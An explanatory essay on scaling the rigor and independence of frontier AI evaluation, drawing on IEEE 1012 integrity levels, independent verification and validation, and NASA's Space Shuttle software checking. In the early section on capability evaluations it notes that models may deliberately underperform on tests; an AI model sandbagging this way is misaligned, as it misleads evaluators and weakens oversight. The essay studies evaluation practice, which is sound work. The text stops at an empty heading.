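# Scaling the rigor and independence of AI evaluation to the consequences of failure

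## Background: evaluation, verification and independence

Safety-critical engineering is the design of systems whose failure can kill people or do grave damage, such as flight controls, railway signals and pacemakers. Engineers in these fields decide how thoroughly to check a system based on how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. For the most dangerous systems, they also bring in checkers from outside the team that built them. Companies that develop frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, test their products too. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), which proposes outside audits of these companies, describes the standards for working with outside assessors as nascent. It also finds that developers can strongly influence when these assessments happen, how much they cover and what the public learns.

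Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement is part of a voluntary accord with the White House, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

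How much an auditor's report means depends on how far the auditor looked and who could stop the audit. Older engineering practice therefore raises two questions for AI. The first is whether levels of checking, tied to the consequences of failure, can structure the evaluation of frontier models. The second is what independence has required in practice in the organizations that took it seriously.

### What evaluators of frontier models test

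Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of AI models, AI systems or the organizations that run them. Evaluators of frontier models mostly test the models' dangerous capabilities, their behavior and the strength of their safeguards.

In a capability evaluation, testers try to find out what the model can do at its best. They give it tools, plenty of time and a practice network to break into, and record how far it gets. In a behavior evaluation, they watch what the model does when nobody has asked for harm. They might give it an ordinary office task that it could finish faster by entering a system without permission. In a safeguard evaluation, they test whether a determined user could get the publicly available version to help with a break-in. They do this by attacking the protections around the model, such as its training to refuse,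 the filters on its output and the monitoring of accounts.

How much each of these results matters depends on the others. If a model can break into computer systems, it needs safeguards that reliably stop people from using it to do so, and it should not break in unprompted. A model without that skill needs little protection against such misuse.

A capability test is also better evidence that a model can do something than that it can't. A model that gets into the network has shown that it can, but one that fails may have been given poor tools or may have deliberately held back. Brundage and colleagues expect such strategic underperformance to become more likely as AI systems grow more capable.

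An audit is broader than any of these tests. In the same proposal, it means a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims. The broader scope matters because a model that does well on every test can still be stolen.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a product conforms to its specification, from validation, which checks that it does what its users and its purpose need. Both presuppose a clear account of what the product should do, which a frontier model mostly lacks. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a National Academies report from a committee that examined the Space Shuttle's software in the early 1990s, traces the two words to the Latin *veritas* (truth) and *valere* (to be worth).

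A pacemaker can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose its specification calls for a pulse whenever the heart has gone a full second without a beat. Engineers can verify that by feeding the device a recorded pause and timing the pulse. If one second is the wrong interval for patients who are climbing stairs, the device will pass this test and still fail those patients. Only validation catches such an error, because the mistake is in the specification itself. The 2005 edition of standard 1012, which governs this work and is published by the engineers' association IEEE, described validation as evidence that the software solves the right problem, for instance that it models physical laws correctly and makes proper assumptions about the system around it (IEEE, 2005). The current edition keeps the same two questions and applies them to hardware and whole systems as well as software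 (IEEE, 2025).

The committee noted that practitioners had stopped treating verification and validation as separate jobs and ran them as one effort. Practitioners also run them alongside development because, according to IEEE, flaws are cheaper to repair when found early.

Nobody writes a complete specification of what a frontier model will be able to do, so its developers train it and then find out. A capability evaluation is therefore more like exploration than verification against a specification, and a good result cannot mean that the model conforms to one.

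Validation is difficult for a different reason. It requires an intended use, and a general-purpose model has thousands. Brundage and colleagues contrast frontier AI with earlier technologies, which people used in narrower and better-defined domains.

Some verification is still possible. If a developer writes down how its model should behave, testers can compare the model's behavior with the document. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming any specific claim, such as a company's figure for the computing power used in training, so the claim takes the place of the specification. This is useful, but it can only check claims that a company has chosen to make.

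### Risk, a game and a pacemaker

*Systems and software engineering* (2019), a shared ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary, defines the level of a risk as its magnitude, expressed as a combination of consequences and their likelihood, where likelihood is the chance of something happening. Considering only one of these can be misleading. Suppose a phone game crashes for one player in a hundred every day and each loses ten minutes, while a software fault stops a pacemaker in one patient in a hundred thousand each year. The game fails far more often, but among a million patients the pacemaker fault would affect ten people a year, and some of them may die.

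If a pacemaker and a game were both checked to the pacemaker's standard, the game's makers would spend months proving that the scoring works under conditions no player will ever meet. If both were checked to the game's standard, patients would receive an implant that somebody had tried out for an afternoon. A standard halfway between the two would be too strict for the game and too lax for the pacemaker.

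The American Hospital Association describes a Class I recall, the most serious kind, that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued for certain Boston Scientific pacemakers. A software-related battery problem could put the devices into a "Safety Mode" with limited pacing, and the FDA warned that continued use without a software update could lead to serious injury or death.

In its nonbinding guidance *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), the FDA asks manufacturers for either Basic or Enhanced documentation of how they designed, developed and tested their software. According to Rimsys, which sells software to makers of regulated products, the Enhanced level applies where a flaw could create a hazardous situation with "a probable risk of death or serious injury", and the Basic level applies in all other cases.

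Likelihood is the harder ingredient to estimate, and how hard depends on the way a system fails. In a companion standard on integrity levels, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), the three bodies list several routes to a dangerous condition:

- random failures, such as a component wearing out;
- systematic failures, such as a programming error that sits in every copy of the product;
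- failures from interactions between parts that each work as they should;
- failures from interactions between the system and its surroundings, including an attacker.

Engineers can calculate how often components wear out by counting past failures. They cannot do this for a design error that nobody has found or an attacker who has not yet tried. Almost all the concerns about frontier models, especially misuse and unintended behavior, involve failures that are similarly hard to count.

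### How bad, how deep, how sure

Readers of safety documents easily confuse three quantities, partly because the documents attach the word "level" to all of them.

How bad a failure would be depends on the system and on where people use it. The same language model can do little harm when it drafts a birthday poem and a great deal when it recommends a drug dose. Testing does not change how much harm a failure could do, though redesigning the system or narrowing its use might.

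Checkers can examine a system in more or less depth, and IEEE split this choice into intensity and rigor. Intensity is how much of the system's normal and abnormal operation they analyze. Rigor is how formal their techniques are and how carefully they record the work. The National Academies committee sorted checking into comprehensive, focused and limited. A focused effort examines a few critical functions in depth, while a limited one is cursory and gives checkers little information about how the software will behave in abnormal conditions. Where an undiscovered error would be very costly, the committee wanted wider coverage "regardless of the cost". It also observed that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to narrow the coverage instead.

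Evaluators cannot choose how confident to be in a system after checking it, because the confidence they can justify is a result of the evaluation. ISO/IEC/IEEE insist that this confidence is different from the probability that the system is in fact safe. For example, a pacemaker with no flaws and no test records is safe, but nobody is justified in claiming that it is.

Deeper evaluation usually increases confidence in the findings, but how much varies. A month of skilled testing may add almost no confidence if the model deliberately underperforms. Findings can also become outdated. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or to the software around it can make parts of an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks, even though the severity of a failure and the depth of the original work are unchanged.

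The standards bodies have not settled which of these quantities an "integrity level" grades. IEEE's four levels describe how important the software is to its user, and each requires a minimum set of checking tasks. ISO/IEC/IEEE defines an integrity level as a "degree of confidence" that the system meets a particular claim about reducing risk, and notes that the communities concerned have never agreed on what "integrity" means in the phrase. The IEEE sense is more useful for deciding how much checking to do. In that sense, an integrity level is a grade that engineers give to a system or a part of one, usually based on the severity and likelihood of its failures.

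The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose measure how much confidence an audit of an AI company can give. Whereas a high integrity level indicates that a system's failure could do serious harm, a high Assurance Level means only that the audit justifies high confidence in its findings, however dangerous the company's models may be.

### Levels need experience

ISO/IEC/IEEE attach a condition to what looks like the obvious thing to borrow for AI, a table that turns severity and likelihood into a list of required checks. An organization may define integrity levels for a field only if "a substantial body of relevant experience exists" and the people drawing up the levels understand that experience well. The requirement makes sense because a rule that software of a certain grade needs certain tests summarizes what has gone wrong before and which tests would have caught it.

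Frontier models do not easily meet this condition. Brundage and colleagues point out that the risks of the most capable systems are the least understood because those systems are new. They count a system as frontier only while its performance is within about a year of the best, so experience accumulates mostly with models that are no longer at the frontier. ISO/IEC/IEEE do not quantify "substantial", so the condition does not rule out integrity levels for frontier AI, but anyone who proposes them has to address it.

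The same standard suggests relying more heavily on assurance cases in fields with a limited track record. An assurance case is a structured argument that some claim about a system is true. Under the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition, it contains the claims, the evidence and assumptions, the arguments that connect them, and a justification for the choice of main claim and method of reasoning. A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

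For a frontier model, the main claim might be that releasing it will not materially help anyone build a biological weapon. One branch of the argument could rest on capability tests and another on safeguard tests, with an explicit assumption that testers drew out the model's full ability. Critics can then see which evidence or assumption to challenge.

The drawback of a safety case is that someone competent has to challenge it. Engineers can follow a table of required checks without debating each one, because earlier engineers already did. A safety case has to be argued from scratch each time, usually by the developer, who wants it to be accepted.

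### Independence

Brundage and colleagues give two reasons to doubt a company's evaluation of its own product and to want outside evaluators. The company may not fully understand the risks of what it has built, and it has commercial reasons to find the product ready. Several of these researchers work for organizations that carry out outside assessments, so they have an interest in concluding that such assessments are needed. The National Academies committee reached much the same view about spacecraft and weapons software three decades earlier.

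Engineers use the term "independent verification and validation" when the organization doing both kinds of checking is independent of the developer in three respects. Technical independence means that the checkers did not build the system. They form their own understanding of it and use their own tools, or test any they share with the developer. Managerial independence means that they sit outside the developer's chain of command, choose what to examine, and report without prior approval. Financial independence means that someone other than the developer controls their budget. IEEE 1012 sets out fuller tests for all three.

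Technical independence helps with gaps in the developers' understanding, since people who didn't build the system may notice problems that its developers have stopped seeing. It doesn't remove commercial pressure, because a skilled outside team can still lose its funding just after it finds a problem, or learn that the part it most wants to examine is out of scope.

Distance from developers can also delay an independent team's findings. US Air Force representatives told the committee that independent teams had found errors that would otherwise have been missed, and that just having a capable team present made developers more careful. They had also found that the farther the checkers were from the daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the people who could act on them. This was the Air Force's account of its own experience, not a measurement, but it fits the committee's view that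 the work is most valuable for the constant communication between checkers and developers. Most of that value is lost if a team is so independent that its report arrives after the launch.

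## IEEE 1012: a standard that ties checking to severity and likelihood

The first edition of IEEE 1012 sorted software into two classes, critical and noncritical. IEEE (1986) defined software as critical if its failure could affect safety or cause large financial or social losses, and required a minimum set of checks for it. The standard only recommended those checks for noncritical software. The US government adopted this edition for federal use.

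The 2004 edition, whose scheme is described below, uses four integrity levels instead of two classes. Two are too few for a project that has to divide a limited budget among many parts, because a fault that could kill a patient and a fault that could wreck a company's billing would both count as critical and require the same minimum checks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software* (2013) endorsed the 2004 edition, with clarifications and exceptions, for software in the safety systems of nuclear power plants. This endorsement matters because IEEE cannot make anyone use its standards. IEEE also warns that following this standard does not automatically prevent deaths or other harm.

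### From a part of the software to a list of checks

The work starts with a criticality analysis, in which the checkers ask what would happen if each requirement, function and component of the software went wrong. They then give each one an integrity level from 1 to 4, with 4 the highest. A part whose failure would not affect the system's operation may need no level.

Each level has a minimum set of tasks, all of which the checkers must do to claim that they conform to the standard. They can add optional tasks, such as an analysis of the algorithms. They must also work with more intensity and rigor at higher levels. IEEE illustrates this with hazard analysis, the search for ways a system could cause harm. At level 4, checkers might consider failures module by module and document the analysis formally. At level 3, they might consider only significant failures and record them informally during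 a design review. An outsider can spot a missing task more easily than a level 4 task done at level 3 depth.

Four rules keep a dangerous part from escaping attention:

- The software system as a whole takes the highest level of any of its parts.
- A tool that inserts or translates code, such as a compiler, takes the level of the code it affects.
- Reused software gets a level based on what it does in the new system, whatever it did before.
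- The checkers keep reviewing the levels throughout development, because a change in the design can raise or lower them.

IEEE recommends that the buyer, the supplier, the developer and any independent authority, such as a regulator, agree on the levels. The developer therefore has a say in the level that determines how much its own work is checked. IEEE partly offsets this by requiring the checkers to document the basis for each level, so that others can challenge it.

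### The matrix

IEEE offers two example schemes for setting the level. A project may use a different one if it maps its own levels to IEEE's tasks and documents the mapping. The matrix below is one of the two examples and comes from an annex to the standard. Its rows show the consequence of an error, and its columns show likelihood, from highest to lowest.

| Consequence | Reasonable | Probable | Occasional | Infrequent |
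|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic**: death, complete mission failure, loss of the system's security and safety, or extensive financial or social loss | 4 | 4 | 4 or 3 | 3 |
| **Critical**: major and permanent injury, partial loss of the mission, major system damage, or major financial or social loss | 4 | 4 or 3 | 3 | 2 or 1 |
| **Marginal**: severe injury or illness, a degraded secondary mission, or some financial or social loss | 3 | 3 or 2 | 2 or 1 | 1 |
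| **Negligible**: minor injury or illness, a minor effect on performance, or inconvenience to operators | 2 | 2 or 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Reasonable" is the highest of the four likelihood categories, though the word doesn't make that obvious. IEEE does not assign numbers to the categories but notes that some industries may express them as probabilities.

The columns grade the likelihood of an operating state that contributes to the error, not the likelihood of a failure. Suppose that a car's software miscalculates the braking distance, but only when the road is icy and the car is towing a trailer. Every copy of the software contains the mistake, but it causes harm only in that state. The manufacturer can estimate how often its customers tow trailers on ice even if it has no failures to count.

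This partly avoids the difficulty of undiscovered design errors, but someone still has to think of ice and trailers together. The estimate also helps little against an attacker, who can put a system into a rare state on purpose.

Six of the sixteen cells contain two levels. IEEE let the levels overlap to allow for different views of acceptable risk in different applications. The people assigning the level choose between the two based on how the system will be used and what could reduce the risk. For example, an error that could kill someone in a state that arises occasionally can be level 4 or level 3. These levels differ in the tasks they require, the depth of the work and the independence that IEEE associates with them. A developer that pays for the checks has a reason to prefer level 3.

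The matrix also assigns fairly low levels to errors when the state that contributes to them is rare, except in the top row, where errors that could kill stay at level 3 or above. An error that could cause a permanent injury can end up at level 1 if the contributing state is infrequent, alongside errors that merely inconvenience an operator.

### Mitigation instead of likelihood

IEEE's other example scheme leaves out likelihood. It combines the consequence of an error with the possibility of mitigating it:

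- **Level 4**: grave consequences, such as loss of life, with no possible mitigation.
- **Level 3**: serious consequences, such as permanent injury, with partial to complete mitigation possible.
- **Level 2**: minor consequences, with complete mitigation possible.
- **Level 1**: negligible consequences that need no mitigation.

This scheme is useful when nobody can estimate how often a dangerous state will arise, but some errors don't fit any of its levels. An error that could kill someone, but that an alarm would usually catch in time, is too severe for the description of level 3 and too easy to mitigate for level 4. The matrix has a cell for every combination of severity and likelihood, but it requires an estimate of likelihood.

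A redesign can also lower a level, and IEEE 1012 allows the checkers to recommend technical or procedural changes for that purpose. For example, adding a mechanical switch that cuts the power to a dangerous motor could justify a lower level, and therefore less checking, for the software that controls the motor. This is sensible if the switch works, but if it fails, safety depends on software that the project hasn't checked enough.

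### An infusion pump, from hazard to tasks

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse sets. Suppose a manufacturer is developing one for strong painkillers. The hazard is an overdose, and the consequence is catastrophic because too much of the drug can stop the patient's breathing.

The checkers look for errors that could lead to an overdose. For example, the pump might pause because of a blocked tube, the nurse might lower the rate during the pause, and the software might then restart at the old, higher rate. The operating state that contributes to this error is a rate change during a blockage. If the manufacturer learns from hospitals that such changes happen occasionally, the matrix gives level 4 or 3.

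To choose between them, the checkers ask what else would prevent the overdose. A mechanical limit on the flow would not help, because the old rate was permitted. An alarm would not help either, because the pump's sensors would detect nothing abnormal. The checkers therefore choose level 4 for the software that controls the dose.

The pump also records how much of the drug it has used so that the hospital can reorder. A wrong entry is an inconvenience, so if the state that contributes to it arises occasionally, the record-keeping software is level 1. The pump's software as a whole is still level 4. If the record-keeping software could fill up the memory and disrupt the dose, its failure could have the same consequences as a failure of the dose software, and it would need a higher level.

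The checkers can now look up their tasks. This is a selection from IEEE's minimum list:

| Task | Levels that require it |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the software requirements | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Evaluate the software design | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Test the complete system | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Evaluate the source code and its documentation | 4, 3, 2 |
| Test individual components | 4, 3, 2 |
| Evaluate the operating procedures | 4, 3 |
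| Audit the installed configuration | 4, 3 |
| Analyze the division of requirements among hardware, software and users | 4 |
| Verify the contract | 4 |

Checking the dose software begins before anyone writes code. The checkers confirm that the contract meets the users' needs. They also examine how the design divides work between the pump and the nurse, including whether it relies on a busy nurse to notice the wrong rate after a blockage. When they evaluate the requirements, they may find that nobody has specified what the pump should do if the rate changes during a pause. At that stage, the manufacturer can fix the problem by adding a sentence to a document.

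Later, the checkers read the code and test the same sequence, first on the component that controls the rate and then on the complete pump. IEEE 1012 also calls for them to consider users' mistakes. If a nurse types 50 instead of 5, the software should keep the pump out of a dangerous state.

The record-keeping software gets much less attention. At level 1, the checkers evaluate its requirements and design and include it in tests of the complete system, but they do not have to read its code. The developers still test the software themselves, because IEEE treats that testing as part of development.

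Suppose the manufacturer later lets a hospital computer adjust the rate over a wireless network. The checkers have to assess whether the change creates new hazards and whether it affects any of the levels. A computer might adjust the rate far more often than a nurse does, so rate changes during a blockage could become probable. The matrix would then allow only level 4. The wireless software, which may previously have only sent reorders, can now cause an overdose, so it needs a new level and the checkers have to analyze its security again.

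### When the checkers cannot see inside

The manufacturer might have bought the wireless software from another company. In that case, the checkers may lack the design documents and source code that many of the tasks require. IEEE lists ways to compensate, in decreasing order of desirability:

1. Replace the missing tasks with others. The checkers could run the software on many inputs and check the outputs, or review the results of the developer's own quality checks.
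2. Find other sources of information, such as the software's record in similar systems or interviews with its developers.
3. Reconstruct the missing design information by reverse engineering.
4. Build an independent prototype and compare its performance with that of the purchased software.

IEEE acknowledges that the methods it prefers have weaknesses. Testing from the outside misses errors that don't affect the outputs, and a review of the developer's results is "not a totally independent analysis". A good record elsewhere may not carry over to a system with different users and technology. When a project needs high confidence, IEEE suggests combining several methods so that the strengths of one make up for the weaknesses of another.

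### Tests of independence

An integrity level determines which checks are required, but IEEE 1012 leaves open which organization performs them. The standard's annex on independence provides fairly concrete tests for making that choice.

Most of the standard's detail on technical independence concerns tools. If checkers share a tool with the developer, a fault in that tool can hide a fault in the software, even from checkers who had no part in the development. IEEE 1012 allows them to share compilers and similar utilities, as well as simulations that would be too expensive to build twice, provided that they test these tools. Off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use are exempt from this testing, and for those it matters most to verify the input data.

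Managerial independence requires the checkers to be separate from the program's managers as well as from the developers. A program manager who has to meet a launch date can put as much pressure on a checker as a programmer can. The checkers choose what to examine, which techniques to use, when to do the work and which problems to pursue. They send their findings to the developers and the program managers at the same time, and the developers may not apply pressure, "direct or indirect", to change what the checkers tell the managers.

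IEEE keeps the budget out of the developer's control to prevent anyone from diverting the money before the checkers finish or using it to influence them.

Few projects meet all of these tests, so IEEE describes five common arrangements and rates each one.

| Form | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
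| Integrated | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

In the **classical** form, one organization develops the system and a separate one checks it. The two still work closely so that the developers can act on findings quickly. IEEE notes that level 4 software generally requires this form, but the requirement comes from regulations and other standards imposed on the project. A company could use its own employees as checkers at level 4 and still follow IEEE 1012 if no regulator or customer objected.

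The **modified** form is common in large programs where the buyer hands the whole project to a lead contractor. The contractor does some or all of the development, chooses the checkers and receives their reports, which compromises managerial independence. IEEE considers this form appropriate for level 3. It rates the financial independence as rigorous because the checkers have a separate budget. That rating seems generous, since checkers who want to be hired again have a reason to stay on good terms with the company that chose them.

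**Integrated** checkers have their own management and funding but work alongside the developers, reviewing unfinished work and attending their inspections. The developers get feedback quickly, but the checkers may absorb the developers' view of the problem, so IEEE lowers the technical rating.

With **internal** checking, the developer uses its own staff, preferably people who did not work on the product. They know the system well but may share the assumptions that caused their colleagues to miss an error. Those colleagues can also discourage them from looking too hard, and the developer can move their budget to development problems. IEEE finds that projects use this form when nobody has specified a degree of independence and the project values the staff's knowledge more than objectivity.

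**Embedded** checkers also come from the developer's organization, but they have a narrower job. They make sure the developers follow procedures, and nobody specifically asks them to question the original solution or run independent tests. NASA and its outside reviewers disagreed over whether this kind of checking was enough for the Space Shuttle.

IEEE does not match the integrated, internal and embedded forms to particular levels. Its advice for level 3 allows a fairly serious compromise of managerial independence. The choice in the matrix's "4 or 3" cells therefore matters more than it appears to, because choosing 3 can mean that the checkers report to the company whose work they are checking.

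### What has changed since 2004

IEEE (2012) extended the standard to hardware and whole systems and kept annexes on the risk-based scheme and on independence. IEEE approved the current edition in November 2024 and published it in August 2025. Its stated purpose still includes identifying minimum tasks for a four-level integrity scheme.

IEEE's keywords for the current edition include artificial intelligence, machine learning, Agile (developing software in short cycles) and software as a service (software that a provider runs and can update for all its customers at once). The keywords show that AI comes up in the standard, but they do not establish that anyone has worked out which tasks an AI model of a given level should undergo.

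### A proposal to regulate AI with the matrix

IEEE-USA, the IEEE arm for its roughly 150,000 US members, wants policymakers to borrow from IEEE 1012. It made an early case for this in *Response to the AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), a comment on draft guidance from NIST, the US government's standards agency. NIST had mentioned implementation tiers in a concept paper but left them out of the draft. IEEE-USA asked for tiers in the final version, with the strictest risk management for systems that affect human life, well-being and liberty, and another tier for systems that affect substantial opportunities. It recommended IEEE 1012 as an example of a standard that requires more intensive checking, including independent verification and validation, where the public needs protection.

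These suggested tiers depend on impact alone, while the matrix also accounts for likelihood. In the same comment, IEEE-USA pointed out that general-purpose systems must handle unpredictable inputs and need a form of evaluation designed for them, but it did not explain how the tiers would apply to such systems.

A longer proposal, IEEE-USA's *Practical Strategies for Regulation and Risk Management from the IEEE1012 Standard*, followed in August 2023. In it, Jeanna Matthews, vice chair of IEEE-USA's AI Policy Committee, and colleagues argue for applying the standard's approach to risk to AI regulation. The abstract lists concerns ranging from automated decisions about hiring, housing, credit and criminal justice to threats to infrastructure and to humanity's existence.

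Policymakers would adapt the matrix and attach legal requirements to each tier of risk, according to Sumability's *New IEEE Standard Outlines Risk-Based Approach for AI Regulation*, a machine-written summary of an article about the proposal. They could make independent review mandatory for high-risk systems but not for low-risk ones. The requirements would cover a system's whole life, including its development before anyone uses it.

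The proposal is most convincing for systems with a specific use. If an employer uses AI to screen job applications, a regulator can describe the harm of a wrongful rejection and estimate how often the system will receive an unusual application. Both steps are harder for a frontier model, which has no single use to grade. IEEE-USA also has some interest in the outcome, because IEEE develops and sells the standard.

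IEEE-USA's board cited the proposal that November in *Effective Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The document called for proper vetting of any AI system likely to harm individuals or society, "regardless of its use context". That is hard to reconcile with IEEE 1012, where the level depends on the intended use, so the same software can be level 1 in one product and level 4 in another.

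## NASA: from the Space Shuttle to today's verification program

IEEE 1012 describes several degrees of independence but mostly leaves the choice among them to a project, its customers and its regulators. NASA argued for years over that choice for the Space Shuttle. The public record of the argument covers what outside checkers found in the Shuttle's software, whom they answered to and how close they came to losing their contract.

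The Shuttle could not fly without this software. Steering by hand during ascent or reentry was impractical because some events had to happen within milliseconds of the planned time, according to the US Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO, 1991). Four onboard computers ran the same primary software, and a fifth ran backup software that the commander could engage by pressing a button. NASA changed thousands of lines of code for each flight, and every change could introduce an error.

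### Outside checkers after Challenger

Reviews after the loss of the Shuttle Challenger and its crew in January 1986 examined the Shuttle's software, although software had not caused the accident. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, objected to suggestions from NASA managers that the agency could cut back on expensive software tests. He warned that even a small change to one part of a program could cause errors in another.

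The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) gives the fullest account of what happened next. The Research Council is the operating arm of the National Academies, and the committee that wrote the report is the one that defined comprehensive, focused and limited checking. An earlier Research Council panel had found in 1988 that IBM, which wrote the primary software, was also doing the checking that NASA called independent. NASA's Johnson Space Center added some checks of its own. The panel wanted NASA to give responsibility for the independent checking to people outside both the Shuttle program and the NASA centers that developed and operated the Shuttle.

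A House committee made a similar recommendation that March. In May 1988, NASA expanded an existing contract with the company Intermetrics to pay for 40 outside checkers.

The effort soon shrank. By 1992, Intermetrics had 24 people working on it, and they covered 6 functions, down from 15. They still examined guidance and navigation, for example, but no longer examined the management of redundant equipment or the tools for the flight software.

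### Who checked, who directed and who paid

The committee traced the lines of authority and money. They ran roughly as follows in 1992:

| Organization | Role | Reported to | Source of funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Rockwell and Rocketdyne | Wrote the primary, backup and main-engine software | Shuttle program | Shuttle program |
| The developers' own checking teams | Checked their employer's software | A separate part of the same company | Their employer |
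| Intermetrics and its subcontractor, Smith Advanced Technology | Examined selected functions in depth | Shuttle program, at the same level as the developers | Shuttle program |
| Johnson Space Center's safety and quality office | Oversaw the process | The center's director | Partly the Shuttle program, partly NASA headquarters |

The National Research Council judged that Intermetrics had good technical independence but little managerial or financial independence. As a separate company with its own analysis tools, Intermetrics could form its own view of the software. But it took direction and money from the Shuttle program office, which also had to get the Shuttle launched. If that office rejected a warning, Intermetrics could not appeal to a higher authority.

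NASA headquarters defined independent checkers as being neither the developer nor the acquirer of the software, and Intermetrics met that definition. But the definition did not stop the acquirer from choosing what the checkers examined, and a board within the Shuttle program made that choice.

By contrast, the Johnson office had too few people and too little authority to make much use of its independence. It reported to the center's director, so the National Academies committee considered it managerially independent of the Shuttle program, although the program paid for part of its checking work. The committee found that the one civil servant assigned to software safety could do little more than attend meetings, and that the safety offices at NASA's centers could not compel contractors to hand over the information they needed.

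NASA could have given the Intermetrics contract to the safety office at headquarters, which was outside the Shuttle program. The committee noted that the Air Force and Navy sometimes used such an arrangement.

Even the technical independence was incomplete, because Intermetrics also supplied the compiler, which translated the programmers' code into instructions for the Shuttle's computers. It was therefore checking software that depended on one of its own products. Its staff did report three errors in the library of functions that supported the programming language, so they were evidently willing to criticize work closely related to their own, but a company that sells a compiler might still be slow to suspect it of errors.

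Intermetrics' close knowledge of the tools also helped. When NASA upgraded the computers, programmers mistakenly used parts of memory addresses that the processor reserved for itself. Running the affected instructions would have sent the program to unknown locations. Intermetrics wrote five reports on the problem, and the solution included changes to the compiler.

### A satellite rescue and a missed error

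In May 1992, while the committee was at work, the Shuttle Endeavour made its first flight, on a mission to meet and repair a communications satellite called Intelsat. The Lambert routine, a Shuttle program meant to calculate the engine firings for the rendezvous, failed to reach an answer.

The problem arose because the software stored the Shuttle's position and velocity in double precision but stored the limits on the calculation in single precision, which holds fewer digits. NASA nearly abandoned the rescue, but ground staff worked around the problem by sending up a suitable value for the Shuttle's position and velocity.

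Intermetrics had already been looking for this kind of mismatch, because the Shuttle program's software board had asked it and the developers to search for more after an earlier report of a precision problem. According to the National Research Council, Intermetrics built a tool for the search and found more than 3,400 places in the primary software where the code mixed the two precisions. Before Intermetrics had investigated all of them in detail, the program limited the work to functions on the safety-critical list to save money, and the Lambert routine was not on that list.

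The committee thought that Intermetrics "may well have discovered" the error if the program had let it continue. This judgment is counterfactual, and a team with thousands of mismatches to examine could have overlooked the one that mattered. But the checkers had the right tool and were working on the right problem when the people who controlled their budget stopped them. The case shows fairly directly how a lack of managerial and financial independence can let an error go undetected.

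The case also shows the danger of rating software on crew safety alone. NASA asked whether a failure of the Lambert routine would endanger the crew, and it would not. The example matrix in IEEE 1012 also counts harm to the mission and lists complete mission failure as catastrophic. A rating on that scale might have kept the routine in the search. The committee recommended that independent checkers also examine some noncritical functions, because errors in them can cause critical situations.

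The developers' tests could not have caught the error, because the mistake was in the specification. NASA's requirements stated the precision of the variables, and IBM followed them. A senior member of IBM's technical staff told *Aviation Week & Space Technology* that the software had been "properly coded" and had therefore passed all its preflight tests. The routine passed verification but failed validation. According to the committee, the organizations involved then blamed one another. NASA had made a loosely defined "flight software community" responsible for the requirements, so in practice no single organization was responsible for them.

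NASA had also left each developer to write its own coding rules. Rockwell required a written justification before programmers put a double-precision result into a single-precision variable, while IBM had no rule against mixing the two. Some contractors treated their procedures as trade secrets. The committee wanted NASA to set common guidelines and make the companies share what they had learned.

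### Were the checkers worth $3.2 million a year?

Managers of the Shuttle program had wanted to drop the outside checkers since at least 1990. They told GAO that Intermetrics' advice had been of little use and that NASA's own checks would have caught any serious problem the company found. By the time of the audit, the program had carried out only 6 of the company's 219 recommendations. It had dismissed the others, scheduled them for later versions of the software, or not yet decided what to do with them. The managers also pointed to NASA's good record with software and said they could spend the money better elsewhere.

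The figure of 6 out of 219 could mean that most of the recommendations were poor, or that the program was reluctant to act on good ones. The program itself decided which recommendations to accept, and it also wanted to stop paying for them. GAO sided with the checkers and recommended that NASA put them outside the program's control.

NASA then asked the Research Council for another opinion. It told the Council's committee to consider the need for independent checking without evaluating Intermetrics, which did the checking. That made the committee's job harder because, as it pointed out, the case for keeping the checkers depended partly on how good they were.

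Its best evidence was a count of errors, which NASA graded from Severity 1, for errors that could destroy the Shuttle or kill its crew, to Severity 5, for trivial ones. Another grade, Severity 1N, covered potentially deadly errors that could arise only in situations that procedures or physical limits ruled out. Unlike the levels in IEEE's matrix, these grades did not depend on likelihood.

The National Research Council found that Intermetrics and its subcontractor had written or prompted 37 error reports since 1988. Twelve concerned Severity 1 errors and three concerned Severity 1N errors. The contract had cost between $3.2 million and $4 million a year for about four years, so each Severity 1 error cost somewhat more than $1 million to find.

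This count does not show how many of the 12 errors would have reached a flight without Intermetrics. Later tests might have caught some of the errors that Intermetrics found, as the Shuttle's managers claimed. By IBM's measures, the developers' own checking found about 98 percent of errors in the primary software before each new version's first release. Since 1981, people had reported 16 Severity 1 errors in released versions. Eight had remained in code that flew, and none of those eight had caused trouble during a flight.

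Four of the 12 are more persuasive, because it is clear why the developers would have missed them. They involved the interaction between IBM's primary software and Rockwell's backup. One could have shut down all the main engines, and the other three could have destroyed the Shuttle if the crew had needed the backup while aborting an ascent. In their inspections, the developers relied on the other contractors' descriptions of their software and did not probe further, whereas Intermetrics was specifically assigned to look at the whole system.

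The committee also worried about rare situations, such as a launch abort after several failures. In a NASA-sponsored study, Herbert Hecht of the company SoHaR had examined errors in two versions of the Shuttle's software and found that rare conditions were the leading cause of the problems that emerged late in testing. He estimated that better treatment of rare conditions could prevent over half of all failures and over two-thirds of the most severe ones. This complicates any scheme that reduces checking when a dangerous state is infrequent, because although an error in such a state has fewer chances to do harm, testers also have fewer chances to notice it.

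### Insurance against an unknown risk

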